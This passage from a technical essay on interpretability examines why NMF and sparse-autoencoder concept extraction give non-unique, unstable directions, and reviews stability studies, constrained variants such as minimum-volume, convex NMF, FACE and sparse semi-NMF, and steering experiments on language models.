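If we instead subtract component 3 of factorisation 1, channel 1 and the output both become zero in every crop, so the subtraction appears to remove the concept completely. In factorisation 2, subtracting component 1 reduces the output to zero for crop 3, halves it for crop 2 and leaves it unchanged for crop 4. A researcher using factorisation 1 would say that the concept occupies a single direction, and one using factorisation 2 that it is spread over two.

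Even the subtraction that succeeds completely doesn't remove the information. In this table, channels 1 and 3 always add up to 4, and subtracting component 3 leaves channel 3 unchanged, so a later layer could still compute the old output as 4 minus channel 3. Real activations are unlikely to have such an exact relation, but concepts that usually occur together leave traces of each other in the same way.

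### What every exact factorisation agrees on

All exact factorisations reproduce the same table, so they have the same error and lead to the same predictions on the images that went into it. If r equals the rank of A, their directions also span the same space, so deleting that whole space from the activations has the same effect whichever factorisation a researcher started from.

The agreement on predictions covers only the images used for the fit. Suppose a new crop has activations (0, 0, 2, 2). Factorisation 1 rebuilds it exactly, because this vector lies along one of its directions. Factorisation 2, with non-negative usages, can get no closer than about (0.55, 0.91, 1.82, 1.45), which misses 18% of the squared activations and predicts an output of 0.55 where the network gives 0. Factorisation 2 would do better on a crop like (2, 0, 0, 2). Testing each concept bank on new images takes little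 compute and can sometimes show which one fits better, which another run on the old images cannot do.

A direction also appears in every exact factorisation if the tests for partial identifiability described earlier prove it unique, but its usages may still vary. For example, if a table has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), every exact factorisation with two components contains the direction (1, 0), because the first row lies on the edge of the permitted region. The other direction can be (t, 1) for any t from 0 to 1, and the usage of (1, 0) in the second row is then 1 − t. The concept bank must therefore contain (1, 0), but whether the second input contains that concept is undetermined. A claim about an input, or about what contributed to its prediction, needs the usage to be unique as well.

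For an approximate factorisation, all of this applies to the rebuilt table Â. A different approximation with nearly the same error may span a different space.

### Measuring stability by matching directions

Researchers rarely have a proof that a large bank is unique, so they usually repeat the extraction from a new random start and check whether the same directions reappear. They can also vary the sample of images, to see how much the result depends on it, or the number of components r, to see whether a component still appears in a larger or smaller bank.

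The components come out in arbitrary order, so the comparison needs a matching. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, scale every direction to length 1 and define stability as the average cosine under the best one-to-one pairing. For two runs with directions wₖ and w′ₖ, this is

max over pairings π of (1/r) Σₖ cos(wₖ, w′_π(k)).

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently. (For methods in which the sign of a direction is arbitrary, the pairing may also flip signs.)

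The two factorisations of the four-crop table give these cosines:

| | Factorisation 2, component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation 1, component 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.87 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Component 3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

Components 1 and 2 of factorisation 1 both resemble component 3 of factorisation 2, but only one of them can be paired with it. One best pairing matches components 1, 2 and 3 of factorisation 1 with components 3, 2 and 1 of factorisation 2, for an average similarity of 0.74. Another pairing gives exactly the same average, so even the best matching is not unique here.

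A simpler rule matches each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run and lets several directions share a partner. The average then rises to 0.87. Many studies count a direction as reproduced if its cosine with its partner is at least 0.7. By that standard, two of the three directions are reproduced under the one-to-one rule and all three under the nearest-neighbour rule, even though the factorisations have no direction in common.

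The threshold of 0.7 comes from work on directions whose entries can be negative. Two random directions of that kind have a cosine near 0 in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The baseline is much higher for non-negative directions. If every entry is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the cosine of two long vectors is about 0.75, which is above the threshold. Real NMF directions contain many zeros, which lowers the baseline. Still, a stability score for NMF means little unless we know what score unrelated directions from the same layer would get.

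Comparisons between factorisations with different r have the same weakness. With r = 4 and the crops themselves as directions, the closest matches to the three directions of factorisation 1 have cosines of 1, 0.87 and 0.83. These scores are high, even though in the four-component factorisation every crop is a pure example of its own concept.

### How stable the components turn out to be

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* reports that k-means was the most stable of the three methods across subsets of the data, PCA was much less stable, and NMF fell between them.

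Most later measurements concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which many researchers now use for the same job. An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large set. Its usages are non-negative, but the entries of its directions can have either sign, so it resembles semi-NMF. The main difference is that an SAE computes the usages with a single layer, called the encoder, whereas semi-NMF finds them by optimisation for each input. A TopK SAE sets all but the k largest usages to zero.

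Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained several methods four times each on ImageNet activations, changing only the random seed. They could not use plain NMF because many of the activations are negative, so they tried semi-NMF and convex NMF. In convex NMF, the directions must be weighted averages of the data. They also tested their own method, RA-SAE, an SAE whose directions must stay close to such averages. The table below shows the results for DINOv2, an image network, with 2,000 directions. The last column comes from a separate test on synthetic images.

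| Method | Stability | Variance explained | Accuracy on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% | 0.81 |
| ReLU SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% | 0.80 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% | 0.83 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% | 0.76 |
| RA-SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% | 0.94 |

The two NMF variants were much more stable than the ordinary SAEs but explained much less of the activations. Their banks also contained near-duplicates, with a reported coherence (normally the highest cosine between two directions in the same bank) of 0.999. Duplicates may make it easier to find a close match in another run, so I would not read 0.925 as meaning that over 90% of the concepts reappeared.

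Fel and colleagues suggest that the value of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs means half of the concepts remain and half are new. The average alone cannot show this, since it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. But the distribution of cosines in another study supports something like their interpretation.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 directions each on the language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order but different random seeds. They matched features between the two SAEs once by direction and once by encoder weights, and called a feature shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The similarities formed two clusters, one high and one low, and 42% of the features were shared. For an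 SAE with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30%.

With nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in no other run. The share fell slowly with more seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. Pooling SAE runs to count a model's concepts would therefore keep turning up new ones. Overlap between runs was lower with larger banks and higher with longer training.

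More data helps, but the reconstruction improves before the directions settle, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that they have settled. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features strictly matched the reference at 5 million tokens, although the reconstruction was already close to the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched.

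Ghosh and colleagues also prove that two runs on different amounts of data must converge to the same features if the runs share an objective, the samples represent the same population, the optimiser approaches the best solution, and that solution is unique up to order. Non-uniqueness violates the last condition, and more data need not fix it. If we copied the four crops a million times, both factorisations would still be exact.

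In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied the stability of individual features. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature had a counterpart in the other runs, again with a threshold of 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of runs. Increasing the training data to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

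Individual unstable features almost never reappeared in another run, but the space they spanned in one run closely approximated the space they spanned in another, so they were not simply noise. The matrix Q produces the same pattern in NMF by changing the directions within a fixed span.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could produce what they saw by building artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in the same plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. The 20 had counterparts in other runs only about 25% of the time, because many different sets of directions in a plane can reconstruct the data equally well. The experiment shows that the mechanism is sufficient to produce unstable features, but the researchers note that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real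 model.

### Why a stable component may still be unused

Agreement between runs cannot show that later layers use a particular direction, because neither NMF nor an ordinary SAE takes those layers into account. In the three-row example of partial identifiability, every exact factorisation contains the direction (0, 10, 5, 5). If the output depends only on channel 1, this component has a weight of zero and therefore no effect on the output, even though its direction is provably unique.

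Stability also doesn't show that a component matches anything real in the images, because a method can return the same poor answer every time, for instance when its constraints leave it few options. The last column of the table above comes from a test with known answers. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each, taken from sets of 9 to 20, and fitted as many directions as there were objects. They then measured how accurately the best single component for each object signalled its presence. Convex NMF was the most stable method on DINOv2 but had the lowest accuracy of the methods tested on it, at 0.76. This score is weak, since a component that never fires would score 0.56 with nine objects and 0.80 with 20 if each object were equally likely to appear.

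There is some evidence that GPT-2 relies more on stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable and unstable features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured the damage to GPT-2's predictions. Deleting stable features did much more damage, even though they deleted four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the unstable features' lower activity. When they repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, while automatic explanations of the features could still get high scores. Instability is therefore a useful warning sign of a failure that plausible labels miss, but the deletion experiment was needed to show which features GPT-2 depended on.

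### Useful summaries or claims about the network

People disagree about how much all of this matters, and the disagreement is largely about what the components are for.

On one view, a component is a summary, which has to be faithful and legible but not unique. *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* judges methods only by those two standards. Where accuracy of explanation matters most, it proposes discarding the network's final layers and making predictions from the components themselves. The explanation then describes the system in use exactly, although the predictions are slightly less accurate. Another concept bank that would have worked as well is then no more troubling than another classifier.

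Some results also support this view. CRAFT's explanations helped people predict how a husky classifier would behave, and they would have helped just as much if there were an equally good factorisation that nobody had found. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes the philosophical case. It accepts that explanations constructed after training are partial and invite overconfidence, but argues that the same is true of expert human judgement, and that the remedy is to state their limits and test them. Paulo and Belrose take a similar position and recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present such features as one valid approximate decomposition among several.

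I find this convincing for claims we can test directly. "Subtracting (2, 1, 0, 1) from crop 3 removes the output" is true whatever other factorisations exist. But explanations seldom stay in that form. A reader who hears that the network recognised a lemon by its peel will assume that the network has a unit for peel, that it would use the same unit on other lemons, and that no other unit was responsible.

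Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, argue for a stricter standard. They assume that a known number of true components z generated the data and that the network's activations are e = Dz, where D is an unknown invertible matrix. A discovery method that outputs a matrix M identifies the components if Me always equals z up to order and scale. They argue that if a method cannot recover components we know are there, we have no reason to rely on it when we don't know the components.

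Few methods meet this standard without strong assumptions. PCA does if the true components are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie in perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis looks for directions whose usages are statistically independent. It allows the true components to lie in any directions, but they must be independent and at most one can follow a normal distribution. Leemann and colleagues add two methods that allow dependent components. Both rely on the tendency of small changes to different components to affect different pixels in an image. These assumptions play the same role as the scattering conditions for NMF.

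In their example, a ResNet-50 mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, and the explanation attributed the error to darkness. Most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures had dark backgrounds, so the explanation led to a real flaw. If the method had blended darkness with another concept, the engineers could have investigated the wrong one. Concepts that usually occur together cause this kind of error and are also the hardest to separate.

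The stricter standard is most clearly needed for claims that a model lacks a concept. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features could be used to verify that it will never lie. In their runs, many features that appeared with only one seed had clear interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its matched counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. An auditor who had trained only the second SAE would have found no close match for that feature and could have wrongly concluded that the model did not represent such citations. A summary can be faithful on average and still miss rare features, because they contribute little to the error.

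The stricter view also has a weak point, because it assumes that a layer has a true set of components to recover. Paulo and Belrose doubt this, and suggest that the same activations can be usefully divided in many ways, each of which can be divided further. Unstable results do not settle whether a true set exists. In the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues, the 20 features in the plane were real by construction, but the SAEs still did not all find the same ones.

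## Adding constraints and handling negative activations

When several factorisations fit a table equally well, a researcher can choose between them by adding a term to the error or a restriction on U or W. The choice is justified only to the extent that there is a good reason for the addition. For example, the directions for the table [[5, 4], [4, 5]] can be (1, s) and (s, 1) for any s from 0 to 0.8, and the common criteria lead to different parts of that range.

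| Added criterion | Values of s that remain | Share of the row (5, 4) due to component 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse directions | 0 | 56% |
| Sparse usages | 0.8 | 100% |
| Minimum volume | 0.8 | 100% |
| Directions taken from the data | 0.8 | 100% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 0 to 0.8 | 56% to 100% |

### Sparsity penalties

The usual sparsity penalty on the usages changes the objective to

‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + μ Σᵢₖ Uᵢₖ,

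where μ is a positive number that the user chooses. For a single direction of length 1, the penalty lowers the best usage by μ/2 and replaces anything below zero with zero. With μ = 1, a usage of 2 becomes 1.5 and a usage of 0.4 disappears.

We have to fix the scale of the directions first. Otherwise a program could shrink the usages and enlarge the directions, bringing the penalty close to zero without changing the product. How we fix the scale also matters. If the entries of each direction sum to 1, the usages in any exact factorisation of the row (5, 4) sum to 9, so the penalty is the same for every s and doesn't help us choose one. If each direction has length 1, the sum is 9√(1 + s²)/(1 + s), which falls from 9 at s = 0 to 6.4 at s = 0.8. A small penalty then leads to the narrowest cone that still contains the data.

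Penalising the entries of W instead, with the columns of U held at length 1, gives the other end of the range. Both versions are called "sparse NMF", but the row (5, 4) is a pure example of a concept in one and a nearly even mixture of two in the other. Sparse usages make sense if only a few concepts are present at each position, and sparse directions if each concept involves only a few channels. We cannot tell from the activations in this table which assumption is right.

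Neither version of the penalty distinguishes between the two factorisations of the four-crop table, because they are mirror images. Even where the penalty works, it reduces accuracy somewhat. It also removes weak usages first, so a researcher may report that a faint concept is absent when the penalty removed it.

### Minimum volume

Minimum-volume NMF penalises the space that the directions enclose. A common form is

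‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + μ log det(WᵀW + δI),

with the entries of each direction summing to 1. The determinant of WᵀW is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the directions, and the small constant δ keeps the logarithm finite. In the two-row example, the box is a parallelogram with area (1 − s)/(1 + s). The area is 1 at s = 0 and 0.11 at s = 0.8, so the penalty removes the freedom to widen the cone.

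The uniqueness guarantee for this variant requires only the usage table to be sufficiently scattered, not the direction table as well. This helps with network layers, because a researcher can add images in which a concept appears almost alone but cannot change which channels the network uses for it.

If the images don't come close to pure examples, the method can return a unique but wrong answer. Suppose the true concepts in the two-row table are the two channels, and both crops contain both concepts. Minimum volume would still give the directions (5, 4) and (4, 5), each a blend of the two. A single unusual crop outside the main cloud can also pull a direction towards it. In the four-crop table, the two triangles have the same area, so the tie remains.

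### Directions tied to data points

A stricter approach allows only directions that come from the data. Each direction may have to be a row of A, or, as in convex NMF, a weighted average of rows:

W = AᵀC, where C ≥ 0 and each column of C sums to 1.

If such a factorisation is exact and its directions are linearly independent, it is unique. Every row of A lies in the cone of the directions, and every direction lies in the cone of the rows, so the two cones are the same and the directions are their edges. But an exact factorisation of this kind exists only if every component appears alone in some row, which is the separability condition.

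Separability guarantees a unique result for methods that look for the directions among the rows, but not for NMF in general, as the two-row table shows. Barez and colleagues' claim that separability guarantees a unique NMF is therefore too broad.

When the data are not separable, the constraint reduces accuracy. In the four-crop table, the best choice of three crops as directions leaves a squared error of 2 out of 84, or 2.4%. This choice is not unique, because crops 1, 2 and 3 give the same error as crops 1, 2 and 4. On DINOv2, convex NMF also explained less of the variance than semi-NMF, which does not tie its directions to the data.

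In return, the researcher gets a direction with real examples attached, which makes it easier to inspect. The direction may still not represent a single concept. If every crop that shows a dog's ear also shows fur, every average of those crops contains fur too.

### Agreement with the classifier

None of these criteria takes the rest of the network into account. The method in *FACE*, released in October 2025, does so by penalising changes in the classifier's predictions. Let h be the part of the network after the chosen layer, and let softmax be the function that turns class scores into probabilities. With p = softmax(h(A)) and q = softmax(h(UWᵀ)), the objective is

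½‖A − UWᵀ‖²_F + λ · KL(p ‖ q), with U ≥ 0 and W ≥ 0.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. It can detect changes that don't change the top label. If the original probabilities for two classes are 0.9 and 0.1 and the reconstruction gives 0.6 and 0.4, the top label is the same but the divergence is 0.23.

The divergence also limits how far the probabilities can move. By Pinsker's inequality, the sum of their absolute changes is at most √(2·KL). In the example, the limit is 0.67 and the actual change is 0.6. A small reconstruction error gives no comparable limit unless one also knows how strongly the missing part affects the classifier's output.

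FACE follows CRAFT in cutting images into crops, averaging the activations over positions and using 25 components. Multiplicative updates don't apply to the KL term, so FACE takes gradient steps and sets any negative entries to zero after each one. It starts from NNDSVD, uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0005, and stops when the total loss changes by less than 0.001. The paper's convergence argument applies to ordinary projected gradient descent with a small enough step, so it does not cover Adam.

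The tests used 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, 5,000 from five classes of COCO (a collection of everyday scenes) and 4,000 from CelebA (photographs of celebrities) with four labels, such as "gray hair". The classifiers had labelled all these images correctly. The results below are for ResNet-34. The deletion score is the average accuracy lost along the deletion curve, and the insertion score is the average accuracy along the insertion curve, so higher is better for both.

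| Images | Method | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| | CRAFT | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| | FACE | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.596 | 0.632 | 0.883 |
| | CRAFT | 0.600 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| | FACE | 0.458 | 0.894 | 0.971 |
| CelebA | ICE | 0.212 | 0.365 | 0.910 |
| | CRAFT | 0.110 | 0.604 | 0.953 |
| | FACE | 0.021 | 0.635 | 0.971 |

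FACE also scored best on all three measures with a second network, MobileNetV2, where its divergence on ImageNet was 0.221, compared with 0.400 for CRAFT. A run on 1,500 images took only about half a minute on one older graphics card.

It is less clear that the KL term produced these gains. The researchers set λ to 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO. When they varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 at every value they tried from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. A weight of 10⁻²⁵ is effectively no penalty, so by this measure the penalty had no effect at the strength they chose. The 0.302 is also higher than both the 0.220 in the main comparison and CRAFT's 0.240, although the set-up appears to be the same.

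Larger values of λ raised the divergence, to 0.420 at λ = 0.1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. At the true minimum of the objective, giving the KL term more weight can only lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, so the solver must have failed to reach it. The paper says that the optimisation struggles when λ is large. The starting point also affected the result. For the ImageNet class "golf", random starts ended with a divergence of 1.49, compared with 0.09 from NNDSVD.

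The reconstruction errors suggest that the solver or the set-up explains part of FACE's lead. CRAFT minimises only the reconstruction error, so its error could not be higher than FACE's if both methods had fully solved their problems on the same table. But with ResNet-34 on CelebA, CRAFT's error was 0.498 and FACE's was 0.375, and with MobileNetV2, CRAFT's error was higher on all three sets of images. The evidence for the KL term is strongest on CelebA, where the researchers used λ = 10⁵ and report that the deletion and insertion scores kept improving up to about that value.

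Matching the predictions does not make the directions unique. Both terms of the objective depend only on the product UWᵀ, so replacing U and W by UQ and WQ⁻ᵀ changes neither term. Both factorisations of the four-crop table have zero reconstruction error and zero divergence, whatever the classifier. *FACE* does not prove uniqueness, but it argues that agreement with predictions helps to separate useful representations from spurious ones. This is reasonable when choosing between two approximations of A with similar errors, because one may preserve the predictions better, but the KL term does not affect how a given approximation is divided into concepts.

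The paper reports a stability score, which compares the directions found on different subsets of the golf images. It was 0.84 with NNDSVD and 0.64 with random starts. This score measures sensitivity to the data, not whether different starts on the same data lead to the same directions. The researchers did not test whether people find FACE's components easier or harder to understand, and they limited the method to convolutional networks.

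### Activations with negative values

That kind of limit arises partly because plain NMF needs a table without negative entries, and many transformer layers don't produce one. A transformer passes information along a residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds positive or negative values. The layers contain small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), whose hidden units are the neurons. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth variant of ReLU called GELU, whose output can fall to about −0.17. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 multiply the output of such a function by a second quantity that can be positive or negative, so their neurons can have large negative activations.

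The product of two non-negative matrices has no negative entries, so NMF's closest approximation to an activation of −3 is 0. The squared error is therefore at least the sum of the squares of the negative activations. If negative activations account for half of a layer's total squared activation, NMF can explain at most half of that total, however many components it uses.

The quickest way to handle negative activations is to replace them with zero before the factorisation. This is fairly harmless if they are all small, as with GELU, and the added zeros may help make the factorisation unique. But it makes the rows (3, −2) and (3, 0) identical, even though later layers can process them differently.

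Clipping negative activations to zero also breaks the additive model. Suppose two concepts have the directions (2, −1) and (−1, 2), and a token contains one unit of each. Its activations are (1, 1). After clipping, the directions become (2, 0) and (0, 2), but the row is still (1, 1), so NMF finds only half a unit of each concept. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that preprocessing may distort the structure of the activations, and note that most work on layers with negative activations has therefore used semi-NMF.

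Semi-NMF requires only U to be non-negative, so it can use activations with negative values as they are. A concept still can't be present in a negative amount, but components can now cancel each other, as they do in PCA.

### Why semi-NMF has more exact answers

When r equals the rank of A, NMF allows a matrix Q only if both UQ and WQ⁻ᵀ are non-negative. Semi-NMF requires only UQ to be non-negative, so it allows every Q that NMF does and many more.

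In the two-row example, s may now be negative. With s = −0.5, the directions are (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the row (5, 4) has usages of about 9.33 and 8.67. Component 1 adds 9.33 to channel 1, and component 2 subtracts 4.33 from it. Any s between −1 and 0.8 gives an exact fit, and the usages grow without limit as s approaches −1.

In fact, with two or more components, an exact semi-NMF of this kind is never unique unless we add another condition. If U has no negative entries and neither does Q, then UQ has none either. We can therefore always use

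u₁(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ + (u₁ + u₂)w₂ᵀ = u₁w₁ᵀ + u₂w₂ᵀ.

The table [[5, 0], [0, 5]] has a unique exact NMF, but semi-NMF also allows the directions (1, −1) and (0, 1), because the first row is 5 × (1, −1) + 5 × (0, 1). Any uniqueness theorem for semi-NMF, such as the one in *Convex Efficient Coding*, must therefore rely on a further requirement.

### Semi-NMF with a limit on each direction

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) adds such a requirement for language models by letting each direction use only a few neurons. The final version appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

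Each row of their table holds the activations of one MLP layer's neurons at one token. The main experiments used only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini wrote to illustrate 20 concepts. In the notation used here, the procedure is:

1. Fill U with random numbers between 0 and 1, and W with random numbers from a normal distribution.
2. Keep U and set W ← AᵀU(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹. This is ordinary least squares, with a small λ to keep the inverse stable.
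3. In each direction, keep the 1% of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. (For GPT-2, which has fewer neurons, keep 5%.)
4. Keep W and update U by the rule below.
5. Rescale the components without changing the product, and repeat from step 2.

The rule for U is due to Ding and colleagues:

U ← U ⊙ √( ([AW]₊ + U[WᵀW]₋) / ([AW]₋ + U[WᵀW]₊) ).

Here [X]₊ keeps the positive entries of X, [X]₋ keeps the absolute values of the negative ones, and the square root and division apply entry by entry. With one component, the rule replaces a usage with the geometric mean of its current value and its best value. If the current usage is 1 and the best is 4, the next three updates give 2, 2.83 and 3.36. If the best value without the constraint is negative, the usage drops to zero immediately and stays there, as it would under Lee and Seung's rule.

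With step 3, a direction in Llama 3.1 8B uses about 143 of the 14,336 neurons in its layer, which makes it easier to inspect. The step also rules out most of the alternatives that semi-NMF would otherwise allow, because w₁ − w₂ normally involves more neurons than either direction alone. But if two directions use the same 143 neurons, their difference does too, and the exchange above is still permitted. The drawback for optimisation is that W is no longer the best match for U after the cut, so the argument that the error never rises does not apply.

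### Steering language models

To test whether the directions affect a model's output, Shafran and colleagues added each one to the activations while the model continued the words "I think that". They used both signs and seven strengths, and sampled eight continuations for each combination, or 112 per direction. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and on how fluent it was. The main score for a direction is the harmonic mean of the two ratings at its best setting, so it is low if either rating is low. On a sample of 50 ratings, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed well with people's (a rank correlation of 0.8).

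They compared 100 semi-NMF directions per layer with three alternatives:

- directions from large published SAEs, Llama Scope and Gemma Scope
- SAEs with 100 directions, trained on the same 200 sentences
- difference-in-means, which subtracts the average activation over 72 neutral sentences from the average over 72 sentences about a known concept.

Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE at every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and it often matched or beat difference-in-means, which has the advantage of knowing the concept in advance. The paper shows the scores of these alternatives only in a chart. It does give semi-NMF's average scores for Llama, for three kinds of starting point:

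| Start | Layer 0 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 23 | Layer 31 | Average rounds to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 3,325 |
| SVD | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 2,474 |
| K-means | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1,484 |

Semi-NMF did better than the alternatives, but all of these scores are low on a scale that goes up to 2. Letting each direction keep more of its entries made steering weaker. At layer 23, the average score fell from 0.45 to 0.41 when each direction kept 5% of its entries, and to 0.34 when it kept 10%.

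The comparison has some weaknesses. The small SAEs had very little data, which the researchers say made training unstable, although they trained 252 of them to find good settings. For later layers, the description of each concept came from the words that its direction promotes. Success there shows that adding the direction promotes those words in fluent text, but not that the model uses the direction to represent the concept. This limitation also applies to the SAEs, so it does not obviously favour semi-NMF.

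The steering comparison with SAEs and difference-in-means covers only Llama and Gemma, although the paper's abstract also lists GPT-2. On GPT-2 Small, semi-NMF did about as well as published SAEs in a test of whether directions respond to sentences about their concepts. In GPT-2 Large, the researchers studied directions for the seven days of the week. Amplifying the neurons that all seven shared raised the scores of all the day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered most of the others. This is good evidence that these groups of neurons matter, but the experiment used one carefully chosen set of concepts and tested no competing method.

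They also applied semi-NMF to the directions themselves, which merges specific concepts into broader ones, whereas CRAFT's recursion splits concepts into more specific ones. In Llama, a broader direction promoted 46% of the words that its narrower ones promoted most, compared with 5% for randomly chosen directions. In Gemma, the figures were 37% and 0%.

All these experiments used at most 500 components, while published SAEs have tens of thousands. Barez and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the semi-NMF paper, describe the method as competitive in small evaluations and say large-scale comparisons remain limited.

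Shafran and colleagues conclude from the similar scores in the table that the method is robust to the choice of initialisation. But they compared average scores, not the directions, and two runs could find different concepts that steer equally well. They report no test of whether a different initialisation produces the same directions. The closest evidence is semi-NMF's high stability score on DINOv2, but DINOv2 is an image network and that test did not use the 1% rule.
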